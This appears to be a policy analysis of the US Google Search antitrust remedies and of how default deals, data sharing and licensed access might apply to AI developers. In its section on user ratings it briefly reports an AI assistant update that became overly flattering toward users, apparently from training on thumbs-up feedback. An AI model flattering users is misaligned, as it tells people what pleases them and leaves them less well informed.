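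Another of Mehta's reasons was a study suggesting that a ban would cut Google's market share but leave consumers worse off, because most of them prefer Google. The department replies that the study left out the long-run benefits of competition. It adds that such reasoning would protect the most entrenched monopolists. These companies may have better products partly because they shut competitors out, so any shift away from them will look harmful at first.

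The states also oppose the refusal, arguing in their brief that Google's defaults have created an "artificial distribution barrier" (quoted in MLex, *US states argue Google Search antitrust remedies didn't go far enough*, 2026). The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that eight economists, lawyers and technologists also support the cross-appeal. Kimmelman prefers a compromise he calls "pay half". Mehta had declined to consider a partial ban because he had no evidence about one.

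The department's argument about the order of the questions is strong, since Mehta doubted that the remedies would be fully effective without a ban. But this argument doesn't prove that a ban is necessary. The department asks the D.C. Circuit only to set aside his refusal to impose one and send the question back to him. He could then compare a full ban with a partial one.

### An experiment with Google and Bing

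The effect of a ban would depend on why people use Google. They may prefer it, may not bother to change the default, or may never have tried anything else. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment designed to separate these explanations. The researchers recruited US computer users from an online survey panel in March and April 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, and 1,461 of them kept it for the full two months. About 96% were Google users at the start.

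The researchers asked one group of Google users to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% switched to Bing. The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose again. Paying $1 raised Bing's share of this group's searches to 31%, $10 to 64%, and $25 to 74%. Many people evidently had only a weak preference for Google, though some had a strong one. Of those who switched for $10, a third chose to stay with Bing when the payments stopped. In a later survey, two thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

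A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to switch back. Two months later, those who had accepted still did 46% of their searches on Bing. When the researchers asked why they had stayed, 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to build a model of how people choose a search engine. They put the cost of changing the setting at less than a cent per two weeks, but estimated that 34% of users never reconsider their default. Google users who have never tried Bing underrate it. The researchers then simulated several policies for US desktop search. The table shows Google's share under each policy and the change in consumer surplus, which here means the dollar value people get from using the search engine.

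| Simulated policy | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its query and click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

If Bing were the default in Chrome, the 34% of users who never reconsider would stay with it. Of the other 66%, the model predicts that 18% would prefer Bing once they were familiar with it. Bing's share in Chrome would be 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.18, or about 46%. Consumer surplus would fall because many of the users who never reconsider would be better off with Google.

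Allcott and colleagues use the Bing default to approximate a ban on Google paying for default placement, assuming that Bing would outbid other search engines for the vacant defaults. This probably overstates a ban's effect on desktop computers, because Google owns Chrome and would keep the default there without paying anyone. The ban would matter most on iPhones and Android phones, which the experiment didn't test.

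The study supports part of each side's case. Most people prefer Google when they have to choose, as Google argues. But the default keeps them from finding out whether they would like something else, which fits the court's finding that default contracts protected Google's position. For the same reason, the choice screens that Mehta rejected would probably have achieved little on their own, since people would have been choosing between a search engine they knew and one they had never tried.

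The data-sharing result is harder to reconcile with the judgment. To estimate how much extra data helps, Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 new search terms in Bing's records. Each doubling of the number of searches for a term raised the click rate on the top result by roughly the same small amount. With all of Google's data, people would click on Bing's top result in 24.8% of searches, up from 23.5%. Users seemed to care little about small differences in quality. When the extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, Bing's share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, a drop that could have been due to chance.

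The study describes this part of its analysis as more speculative, because it assumes that new search terms behave like established ones. It also covers Bing, which already has a lot of data, and doesn't test the small search engines that the court found have the most to gain. In the model, Bing can't win a default contract by improving, although the court expects better quality to help competitors in this way. The court found that on Windows computers, where Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, the extra searches had helped Bing become "nearly on par with Google".

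Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that shared data will change the market while Google holds the defaults. People who never see a competing search engine won't notice that it has improved. The department similarly argues that the data remedy needs a payment ban to reach its potential.

Three of the study's five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, one had been a litigation consultant for Google, and Microsoft's Bing supplied the search records.

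### Default deals for AI assistants

An assistant that opens at the press of a button has the same advantage as a default search engine. Someone who always gets Gemini may never learn whether Claude would have handled the request better. Defaults may matter less for assistants than for search, because many people install a chatbot deliberately, which is how ChatGPT built its early lead. But once people have settled on an assistant, they may be less likely to switch than search users are, since an assistant can remember earlier conversations and connect to a calendar or email account.

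The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) cites Gemini's growth and Google's arrangement with Apple in support of a payment ban. The growth proves little by itself, because Google has also released better models. The Apple arrangement differs from the older search deals, in which Google pays Apple. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next models on Gemini and use them in a new version of Siri. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year.

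If Google paid Apple to make the Gemini app the default assistant on iPhones, the separate-payment rule and the one-year limit would clearly apply. It is less clear whether they apply to a deal that lets Apple run a Google model under its own brand. The one-year limit covers agreements that require the "use" or "license" of a Google GenAI Product, which could include such a deal. But Apple could argue that the product is Siri, which belongs to Apple.

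Google is allowed to pay Mozilla to make Gemini the default AI product in Firefox, on the same terms as for search. It can build Gemini into its own browser, Chrome, without a contract.

The customer for office software is usually an employer, and the assistant is often built into programs that the employer's staff already use. Mehta wrote Section III mainly for phone makers, carriers and browser developers, so it doesn't fit Gemini inside Gmail or Google Docs well. It also doesn't bind Microsoft, so a similar rule for Microsoft's office programs would need its own legal basis. Google told Mehta that Microsoft ties its Copilot assistant to other software and asked for the same freedom. Mehta saw no evidence of such tying and said the remedies weren't meant to keep Google level with its competitors.

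Even a strict rule of this kind would only help competitors reach users, without giving them a model. If the phone maker offered its assistant button to Anthropic, Anthropic could use its own model, but a start-up without one would still have to build or license it. Apple got access to Gemini by negotiating with Google, and nothing in Section III would have forced Google to agree.

Limits on default placement and bundling are comparatively easy to apply because no model weights or user records change hands, so nobody has to decide whether a competitor can keep them safe. A phone maker still has to check a new assistant's security, especially if it can read messages or make purchases, but it would do the same for any app with those abilities. Enforcers mostly need to examine contracts, payments and refusals to license. The hard cases will involve unwritten conditions. For example, Google might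 offer a phone maker a generous price for default search placement, then withdraw the offer after the phone maker chooses another company's assistant.

### Whether one-year contracts are enough

Separate payments probably help competitors more than the one-year limit does. In the earlier example, Google offered $10 in total for three access points. If Google could tie them together, a competitor that wanted only the assistant button would have to offer more than $10, because the phone maker would lose all three payments. With separate payments, the competitor only has to beat the $3 Google offered for that button.

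Google can respond by raising its offer for the button every year. Suppose Google earns $8 a year from it and a competitor would earn $5. The competitor can't afford to bid more than $5 for long, so Google can win each auction without an exclusivity clause. This is the likely outcome in search. Mehta recognised that Google earns more from each search and can pay its partners more, and Apple still considered Google the best choice for its customers. Yearly contracts let competitors bid more often, but don't increase what they can pay or improve their search engines.

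AI companies may be better able than rival search engines to bid against Google for placement. Some have raised enough capital to pay for placement before it becomes profitable, and Google has no established lead in what it earns from each AI conversation. Yet Judge Mehta offered little more than a "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution".

Deals Google signed when the judgment took effect in February 2026 must end by February 2027, so most partners have yet to go through a full round of renewals. If Google keeps nearly all its search defaults in that round, the case for limiting the payments themselves will be much stronger. For assistants, one-year contracts with separate payments could be enough if several companies can match Google's bids.

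## Sharing index and user data with competitors

Freer contracts don't help a search engine much if its results are worse than Google's. Section IV of the Final Judgment therefore requires Google to give certified competitors, called Qualified Competitors, some of the data behind its results. They get a description of every page in Google's web search index and records of what Google's users searched for and clicked on.

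### What the index data contain

The index data resemble a library catalogue without the books. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to supply these fields for each page:

| Field | What a competitor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Keep track of the page across the dataset |
| Duplicate marker | Avoid collecting the same content many times |
| Map from identifier to web address | Find pages that its own crawler has missed |
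| Time Google first saw the address | Estimate how old the page is |
| Time Google last crawled it | Judge how often a site needs a new visit |
| Spam score | Skip pages that are probably worthless |
| Device flag | Find pages suited to phones |

Suppose a hobbyist has written the only good guide to fitting a kayak rack on a 2009 Honda. If few other sites link to the guide, a small search engine may never find it. Google's URL map would give that search engine the page's address, and a low spam score would suggest that the page is worth crawling. The search engine would still have to crawl the page, extract the text and add it to its own index.

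The duplicate markers could save competitors a lot of work. Removing duplicates helps Google cut about a trillion links to the 100 billion it processes for possible indexing. The crawl times are less informative, because a single date doesn't show how often Google returns to a page. But if Google last visited nearly every page of a news site within the past hour, a competitor can infer that the site needs frequent visits.

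A web address doesn't help a competitor if the website blocks the competitor's crawler. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found some evidence that Google can crawl more sites than its competitors, but little evidence of how common such blocking is.

The court expected the index data to help most with rare queries. Witnesses described an "80–20 problem" in which a new search company can build an index that answers 80% of queries fairly quickly, but the remaining 20% depend on obscure pages that are hard to find. OpenAI is building its own index and aims to answer 80% of ChatGPT's search queries from it. Nick Turley of OpenAI testified that Google's data would speed up that work.

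Apple's Eddy Cue thought a weak search index was the only thing keeping AI companies from competing to be Safari's default. "They're very good at their LLMs," he said, referring to large language models. This suggests that the AI companies needed Google's search index more than its models.

Google must supply the index data only once, within 30 days of a company's certification unless it gets more time. The plaintiffs had asked for regular updates. Judge Mehta thought one snapshot would help competitors get started without letting them rely on Google's crawling for years. But the web keeps changing, so each snapshot starts to go out of date as soon as Google delivers it.

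### What GLUE and RankEmbed do

The user-side data come from two systems that Google uses to rank results. One of them, GLUE, draws on what is essentially a very large table of past searches. Each entry contains the query, its language, the user's location and device type, the results Google showed, and what the user did next, such as clicking, hovering over a link or going back. The table covers the preceding 13 months, according to a Google court filing quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*.

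One part of GLUE, called Navboost, covers clicks on ordinary web results. A witness described it as a "memorization system". It records which results people chose for each query, so its data can't help with a query that nobody has typed before.

RankEmbed is better suited to unfamiliar queries. As PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* explains, the model places queries and documents in a shared mathematical space, where those with similar meanings are close together. It can therefore match "carry a canoe on a small car" with a page about kayak racks, even though they have few words in common. Google trained it on a portion of 70 days of search logs and on human raters' scores for search results. With a hundredth of the data used to train earlier ranking models, it produced better results, especially for rare queries.

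Google has to share the queries and clicks behind both systems, but not the systems themselves, the raters' scores, or the key terms it extracts from queries and pages.

Google must release the user-side data at least twice, because training data need refreshing. The court will set the number of releases after consulting the plaintiffs and the Technical Committee. Before the first release, the plaintiffs and the committee must choose privacy and security safeguards, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. Google must also tell recipients how it sampled and anonymised the data, although the plaintiffs can limit details that would weaken the safeguards.

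### What competitors pay and what they may do

Competitors pay the marginal cost of the data, which the judgment defines as the added direct cost of supplying it. If Google spent $1 billion collecting and organising a dataset, and preparing one more copy costs $200,000 (both figures are invented), the competitor pays $200,000 and contributes nothing towards the $1 billion.

In discussing the index data, the court gave several reasons for this price. A higher price could keep competitors out, and there was no existing market to base a fair price on. Google hadn't proposed a way to value the data, and the court didn't want to regulate prices itself. The court had also removed the most valuable ranking information from the order and limited Google's obligation to a single release. The single-release reason applies less well to the user-side data, which Google must release more than once.

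Under a licence, recipients may use both kinds of data only to serve people through a general search engine, search text ads or a GenAI Product. The plaintiffs feared that the word "serving" might exclude improving algorithms. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia replied that recipients may also use the data for this, as long as the aim is a competitive product in the relevant markets. An AI company could therefore use the click records to improve how its chatbot searches the web.

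Recipients can't sell or share the data without permission from the Technical Committee or the court. Judge Mehta worried that the records would still contain sensitive information after Google applied the safeguards. He allowed for exceptions because a search company might want to form a joint venture with an AI company. Recipients may sell their own search results, even if Google's data helped to produce them. Google also wanted recipients to use the data only to serve people in the United States, but Mehta dropped this condition because many companies run one system for the whole world.

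### Why the court ordered sharing but narrowed it

The court's justification for data sharing starts with a cycle in which more users bring more data, which improves results and attracts more users. Mehta accepted that Google's default contracts didn't create this cycle, but he found that they ensured Google benefited most from it. He therefore treated Google's data advantage as a "fruit" of the violation that a remedy should take away.

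Google's advantage comes from the variety of searches it receives as well as their volume. An analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing during one week found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. For most of these phrases, Bing had no clicks from that week to learn from.

Mehta also thought data sharing was more important because he had refused to ban payments for defaults. Competitors that can't outbid Google need a better or different product, and they can't easily build one without data.

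The plaintiffs asked for more than the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia would grant. They wanted any information about a page that derived "in any part" from user data. The court compared Google's ranking signals to a pyramid, in which simple counts at the bottom feed into more sophisticated scores above them. Under the plaintiffs' wording, Google could have had to disclose the score at the top because one click count fed into it, even if Google's engineers had created most of that score's value.

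The court refused to order disclosure of Google's measure of page quality because most of it comes from the pages themselves and the links between them, rather than from user data. It refused to include page popularity because the plaintiffs hadn't shown how much of that score came from user data. It left out the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of five billion people, places and things, because searches and clicks contribute little to it. It also excluded information that Google gets from partners, such as sports scores and flight data, since competitors can apparently buy it themselves.

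After the court narrowed it, the index request covered data close to what Google had once supplied to Yahoo Japan under a 2010 agreement. This suggests that Google can supply such data without damaging its business, but also that the data may not be enough to change the market. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, warns that the court may have made both data remedies ineffective by narrowing them.

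The criticism is stronger for popularity data than for quality scores. Competitors could have learned from popularity data which of billions of pages people use. The court rejected sharing it for lack of proof, but did not decide that Google was entitled to keep it. Quality scores are more a product of Google's own engineering, and sharing them would have been less closely related to the harm caused by the contracts.

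### How much extra data improves search

The experts in the case disagreed about how much of an effect user data has on search quality. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), the plaintiffs' expert argued that Google's expert had "substantially" understated that effect. The court thought that small search engines, which have the most to gain, would "keep getting better at a faster and faster rate up to some point", after which each addition of data would help less.

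Other evidence suggests smaller gains. Economists Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied changes in how long search engines kept their logs, and reported in 2017 that shorter storage had little measurable effect on the accuracy of results. Allcott and colleagues likewise predicted that all of Google's click data would improve Bing's results only slightly. RankEmbed also shows that a better model can get more from much less data. Notes of a call about ranking signals, published by the US Department of Justice, record that Google's machine-learning models had been using data from shorter periods, such as 90 or 60 days.

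These findings don't necessarily conflict with the court's. Another thousand clicks on "kayak roof rack" would barely improve Bing's results, because Bing already has data on which ones people prefer, but ten clicks on a query new to Bing could help it find the right page. Averages across all searches hide this difference because common queries dominate them. Chiou and Tucker also studied large search engines that kept plenty of recent data, so their result is weak evidence about a company starting with almost none. The case for sharing is strongest for rare queries and small competitors, and the evidence doesn't show that the data would make a large engine like Bing much better.

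Google objected that competitors would free-ride on its work. Its economist, Kevin Murphy, testified that Google would have less reason to improve its search engine if it had to share the benefits with competitors for up to ten years, as the plaintiffs proposed. The plaintiffs' economist, Tasneem Chipty, replied that stronger competitors would give Google more reason to improve. These competitors would also have to develop something different, since users and phone makers have little reason to choose a copy of Google.

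Mehta took the objection seriously enough to limit the number of releases and protect Google's ranking technology. He also doubted that Google would stop investing in its main source of revenue during a race to develop AI. That reasoning is plausible for Google, but it depends on the company having strong competitors in AI. A monopolist without them might well invest less.

Competitors might also use the data to copy Google's methods. The call notes record a view that "just hundreds" of pairs of queries and results would be enough to approximate some of Google's signals. If so, the order adds little to this risk, because anyone can type a few hundred queries into Google and save the results. Click data is harder to obtain. Other notes published by the US Department of Justice record a warning that click and query logs would make Tangram, the system that arranges different features on Google's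 results page, easy to reverse-engineer. Mehta concluded that raw user data wouldn't reveal the "blueprints" of Google's search engine.

### What privacy rules remove

Rare queries are also the most likely to identify someone. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, replacing their names with numbers. Reporters soon identified one woman from her searches.

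PPC Land's *Google ordered to share Glue data system in landmark antitrust ruling* reports that the privacy experts on both sides in the US case thought Google could protect its users, though the data would become somewhat less useful. Google could add noise by slightly changing the counts, or generalise a record by replacing a town with a region. It could also use k-anonymity, which here means releasing a record only if at least *k* people share it.

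Google's experience in Europe shows how much the choice of *k* matters. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer search data to competing search engines. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), Google's first dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. The queries below are invented.

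| Query | Signed-in users | Their searches | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| kayak roof rack | 8,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| kayack roof rack | 45 | 50 | Yes |
| kayak rack 2009 honda no rails | 11 | 14 | No |
| replace strut kayak lift galway | 4 | 5 | No |
| lift kayak after hernia surgery ballina | 1 | 1 | No |

The threshold deletes three of the five queries but only 20 of the 10,070 searches, or about 0.2%. A company that counted searches would think it had received nearly everything, but it would be missing all the queries that a small search engine is least able to answer. The last query combines a medical operation with a small town, which is a good reason to withhold it. The query about the Honda is harmless, but the threshold deletes it too, because a count can't distinguish a sensitive query from an unusual one.

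A second threshold removed more detail from the queries that remained. Google released the rank and click figures for a result only if at least five signed-in users in the same country had seen it on the same type of device. The misspelled "kayack" query would pass the first threshold, but any result for it that only three people in Ireland saw on their phones would lose its figures.

Together, these rules removed more than 90% of unique queries. Google still delivered around 30 billion rows each quarter, but the dataset left out most of what competitors lacked. The data were also four and a half months old on average and gave no location more precise than a country.

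On 16 July 2026, the European Commission rejected this approach. Its order gives competitors daily records, with locations down to small statistical regions, typically of 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants. Competitors can have access for five years instead of the three Google had offered, and the price depends on what sharing costs Google, not on what the data are worth. Google must also share the data with AI chatbots that offer search functions, as the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out. The data remain anonymised, but contracts and audits now control what recipients do with them.

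The Commission has therefore accepted more detailed data in exchange for closer supervision. The added detail makes the data more useful, but contracts and audits can't undo a leak. A hacker who stole the records wouldn't be bound by the contract, and precise locations would make it easier to identify who had typed an unusual query.

The July order has a different legal basis from the US judgment, because it spells out how Google must meet a duty it already had as a designated gatekeeper. This kind of proceeding doesn't decide whether a company broke the law and can't lead to a fine (European Commission, 2026). The European duty covers paid results as well as free ones, while Mehta refused to order the sharing of ads data. But the European duty covers what happened in searches, and it doesn't require Google to share a catalogue of indexed pages, as the US judgment does.

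The US judgment doesn't set a privacy threshold. If the plaintiffs and the Technical Committee copied Google's old European threshold, competitors would lose most of the rare queries that Judge Mehta wanted them to have. The judgment partly guards against this by requiring any cap on the number of releases to take account of how useful the data remain after anonymisation, but more releases can't replace queries that the safeguards delete every time. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) recommends the European Commission's approach, then in draft, as a model for other jurisdictions.

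### Conversations, ratings and agent records

A frontier AI developer also learns from its users, but it records conversations rather than search clicks. Suppose the person behind the Ballina kayak query asks a chatbot instead. She might explain that she is 58, had a hernia operation in March, lives alone and drives a 2009 Honda. After the first answer, she writes that the strap keeps slipping. Like a click back to the search results, her reply indicates that the answer didn't work, but it also explains what went wrong.

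The detail that makes this conversation useful also makes it hard to anonymise. Almost nobody else will have typed the same words, so a rule requiring 30 identical prompts would delete nearly every conversation longer than a simple question. Removing her name wouldn't be enough, since the combination of her age, town, car and operation could identify her. The developer could share a summary, such as "a user had trouble securing a kayak", but a competitor would learn much less from it.

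In late 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, as evidence in their copyright case. The publishers' lawyers must keep the conversations confidential and use them only for the lawsuit. A duty to share conversations with competitors would be more intrusive because the competitors would use them to build products.

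Conversations also contain the model's answers, which a competitor could use for distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A search log shows which pages Google chose, but other people wrote those pages. A conversation log would give the competitor text that the developer's own model produced, including explanations and working code.

Human ratings raise fewer privacy problems when a developer pays people to compare answers to test prompts. These ratings can be very valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human examples and ratings to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. But the ratings reflect the developer's instructions about what counts as a good answer, so sharing them would reveal part of its training method.

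Ratings from ordinary users are closer to search clicks, because a more popular product receives more of them and they cost the developer little to collect. But they can be misleading, since users may approve of an answer simply because it agrees with them, whereas they click on a page about kayaks because they want to read it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the problem.

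Records of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, could be the most useful for training. When an agent tries to fix a program, the record shows which files it read, what it changed and whether the program then passed its tests. A test result is often clearer evidence of success than a click. The same record may contain a customer's source code, passwords and private messages, which raises confidentiality problems even if nobody is identified. Many developers promise business customers that, by default, they will not train on their data. An order to share these records could give competitors material that the developer has agreed not to train on.

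The court's argument about the fruits of a violation could apply to all three kinds of data if a developer had won its users through illegal exclusive deals. But a plaintiff would have to show that the data had made the developer's product better.

The plaintiffs in the Google case failed to show this when they asked for the user data behind Google's AI models. The court found that Google didn't use search clicks in the initial training of its Gemini models because it had decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. Google later used some search data to train the model that writes the AI summaries above its search results, but the plaintiffs never established which data Google used or how much the data mattered. The Gemini app also had no clear lead in accuracy over other chatbots, so Mehta refused to order Google to share the data.

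His distinction between raw user data and engineering would help decide what a developer had to share. Prompts, complaints and users' own ratings are mostly raw user data. Paid ratings probably aren't, since even the plaintiffs agreed that Google could keep its raters' scores. The reasons for charging only marginal cost would also be weaker for paid ratings, because AI companies already buy such data from specialist suppliers and a court could check those prices.

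The model's answers are harder to classify. GLUE's data include the results that Google showed, so the search order requires some sharing of a system's output alongside the user's reaction. A plaintiff could argue that an AI developer should likewise share its model's answers along with users' replies. The developer would respond that those answers are far more useful for copying its model than a list of links is for copying a search engine, and it would probably win under Mehta's reasoning about engineering. A court could let the developer remove the answers, but a competitor that received only a user's complaint that "the strap keeps slipping" wouldn't know which advice had failed.

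## From licensed search results to a duty to sell model access

A new search company needs time to turn Google's index data and click records into a working search engine. Meanwhile, it has to give users good results, because many won't return after a bad first impression. Section V of the Final Judgment therefore requires Google to sell Qualified Competitors results for some of their queries through an API. This is the remedy that most resembles how AI developers sell access to their models.

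### What the search licence gives a competitor

In 2024 OpenAI asked Google to supply search results for ChatGPT, and Google refused. If OpenAI becomes a Qualified Competitor, Google can no longer turn it down.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to give competitors its ranked web results for each query they send, in desktop and mobile versions. Google must also provide spelling corrections, and the maps, images, videos and fact boxes that it already supplies to other syndication customers. Competitors choose which queries to send, so one could answer a common query like "kayak" from its own index and send Google only rarer ones, such as a search for a roof rack for a 2009 Honda.

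Google wanted to keep its usual display rules, which can require a "Powered by Google" badge or forbid the customer to reorder the results. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this because these rules would produce copies of Google. OpenAI, for example, wants to work search results into a chatbot's answer instead of showing a list of links. Google may apply only the least restrictive display terms found in any of its current agreements.

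Google must also give a competitor financial terms no worse than any other customer gets, and equivalent speed and reliability. But the licence doesn't entitle the competitor to results as fast as those on Google's own site. The plaintiffs asked for that standard for search ads, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused it.

The plaintiffs also wanted Google to charge only marginal cost for search results, as it must for data. Judge Mehta rejected this after hearing from Brave, a small company that has built its own search index and sells results from it. Brave argued that no independent search engine could match Google's marginal cost and still cover its own costs. Very cheap results would also attract companies that put their own name on Google's search engine without building their own. A competitor that pays the market rate, however, saves money on every query it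 learns to answer itself.

Google complained that some customers get discounted results because they also show Google's ads, and that a competitor could claim the discount without showing them. Mehta thought this unlikely, since search engines make their money from ads.

Google may keep and use a competitor's queries only to the extent that Google's most restrictive current agreement allows. The competitor also decides how much to tell Google about each user, beyond what Google needs to run the service, detect abuse and obey the law. These terms matter to DuckDuckGo, which competes on privacy.

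Each licence lasts five years from signing, even if the judgment expires first. Google wanted every licence to end with the judgment, but DuckDuckGo pointed out that Google could then shorten a licence by negotiating slowly.

AI companies that license Google's search results may not resell them or use them to train language models. The licence covers the results Google prepares for people. It gives no right to FastSearch, a quicker but less reliable version of Google's search that helps AI models ground their answers. Google offers FastSearch only through its cloud service, and the plaintiffs never asked the court to stop Google from denying that service to competitors.

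### A cap that falls over time

In the first year, a competitor may send Google no more than 40% of its annual US queries. A firm with 100 million queries could send 40 million and would have to answer the other 60 million itself or buy results elsewhere. If it sent Google every query from 1 January, it would reach the cap in late May.

Competitors mainly need help with the last 20% of queries, which suggested a cap of 20%, but nobody had established how rare a query must be before a small search engine struggles with it. Allcott and colleagues had found that more than 38.7% of Bing's desktop searches were for queries that people made fewer than 100 times in a year, so Mehta settled on 40%.

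The cap then declines, and the court will decide how fast after consulting the plaintiffs and the Technical Committee. Mehta considered lowering it in equal steps, from 40% to 32%, 24% and so on. Under that schedule, a firm that stayed at 100 million queries would have an allowance of 8 million in the fifth year. If its queries doubled in the second year, its allowance would rise from 40 million to 64 million despite the lower percentage.

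Google can't agree to let a competitor exceed the cap, and competitors must give the Technical Committee audits of their use. These rules are meant to make competitors independent. Nick Turley of OpenAI testified that if ChatGPT didn't have a self-sufficient index within five years, he would want to rethink the company's strategy. The search engine Brave had stopped using Bing's results about two years after it launched.

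### Ads from Google's auction

Section VI gives competitors a similar five-year licence for search text ads. When someone searches for a kayak rack on a competitor's site, the competitor requests ads from Google. Google runs an auction among its advertisers and returns the winning ads. If the person clicks on one, Google and the competitor share the advertiser's payment. A new search engine can therefore earn money before it has any advertisers of its own.

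The ads licence has no declining cap, and Google may use data from the requests to improve its ad systems. The two licences also differ in how Google can cut off a competitor. If Google believes a competitor has broken the search licence, it may do so immediately, as long as it notifies the Technical Committee at the same time. Under the ads licence, it must give notice first. If the plaintiffs then go to court, Google must wait for a ruling, or for two weeks if the court does nothing.

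Section VI also calls for regular reports on changes to the ad auction. The Technical Committee and the plaintiffs would learn of each significant change, and Google would either disclose the change publicly or explain why it didn't need to.

### The same clauses for an AI model

No court has ordered an AI developer to sell model access on terms like these. The third column below adapts the search licence for a developer that a court has found liable or that a new law covers.

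| Clause | Search licence | Model-access duty by analogy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No worse than any other syndication customer's | No worse than any other API customer's | Large customers get discounts for volume and long commitments |
| Speed | Equivalent to other customers' | Equivalent to other API customers' | The developer can still serve its own assistant faster |
| Version and features | Search features in agreements that existed when the court entered the judgment | Every model and feature sold to others, including later ones | A fixed date would leave the competitor with an old model |
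| Volume | 40% of US queries in the first year, then less | 40% of the competitor's model use in the first year, then less | Many customers never plan to build a model |
| Permitted uses | Queries from the competitor's human users; no resale or model training | Work for the competitor's users; no training on the answers | Software agents write many of the prompts |
| Data retention | The least that any current agreement allows | The shortest period offered to any customer; no training on prompts | The developer may need records to detect misuse |
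| Suspension | Immediate, with notice to the Technical Committee | Notice and time to object, except in an emergency | A sudden cut-off can disable the customer's product |

The price clause could make discounts rarer. Google's economist warned that a most-favoured-customer rule discourages a seller from giving anyone a better deal, because the seller has to offer the same deal to every competitor. A court could limit the comparison to customers that buy similar amounts on similar terms, but it would then have to decide which customers are similar. If the developer uses its best model only in its own products, there is also no other customer's price to compare.

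Freezing features on a fixed date is less of a problem in search, because Google keeps updating the index behind them. An AI model doesn't improve this way. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a duty tied to the models on sale that summer would already be out of date. The duty would have to cover successors, and it would probably also have to require older models to stay available for a while, since customers need time to test their products with a new one.

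The restriction to human users would exclude much of what customers buy. If a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test and the agent calls the model 60 times, a strict reading would cover only the first call, because the programmer typed only that prompt.

Mehta excluded machine-generated queries from the search licence for a different reason. The plaintiffs wanted competitors to be able to send Google invented queries to test and improve their own search engines, while he wanted the licence only to help competitors serve users in the meantime. By that reasoning, a model-access duty could cover any call an agent makes to carry out a user's task. But a company that wanted to copy the model could disguise its training prompts as such tasks. Even in search, it is hard to separate users' queries from machine-generated ones, because a chatbot may turn one question into five searches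 that the user never typed.

The declining cap makes sense for a company training its own model, because it encourages the company to finish the model, but it makes no sense for one that sells contract-checking software to lawyers and competes on its legal knowledge. From the first day, the cap would force the software company to do 60% of its work with other models. Within a few years, the company would lose most of the access the duty was meant to protect. Application developers would need a different licence, without a cap but perhaps with a stricter ban on training.

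Even the unit for a cap on model access is hard to choose. A search query is a few words long, but a request to a model can contain one sentence or an entire code base. A cap on the number of requests would encourage competitors to send the longest and most expensive ones.

The retention clause would conflict with current practice for the strongest models. With Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew its no-storage option and began keeping customer data for 30 days, citing trust and safety. 卜 reports this in *不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Some business customers feared that their data would help Anthropic build competing products. Anthropic said its employees can't read the stored conversations and that it won't train on them. A duty to sell access could allow this storage if it banned the developer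 from using the records for anything other than trust and safety.

A suspension clause also needs an exception for government orders. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide. It wasn't trying to hurt a competitor, and a model-access duty should not force a company in that position to choose between the order and the duty.

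### Neutral Inference

A developer could obey every clause in the table and still favour its own products, because the search licence only compares the treatment of one outside customer with that of another. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose a rule, Neutral Inference, that compares the treatment of outside customers with that of the developer's own products.

They argue that a developer can hold back a competitor without charging it more or openly refusing to supply it. The developer can put the competitor's requests further back in the queue, reject more of them at busy times, or give new features to its own app first. Outsiders can't easily detect this, and the developer can attribute any difference to capacity, safety or abuse prevention.

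The rule would apply only if three conditions held. First, customers would have to depend on the service so much that switching meant rebuilding and retesting their products, or accepting worse quality, higher cost or weaker compliance. A contract-checking company that could replace one model with another in an afternoon wouldn't meet this condition. Second, the developer would have to compete with those customers. Third, it would have to be able to worsen their service without changing the price.

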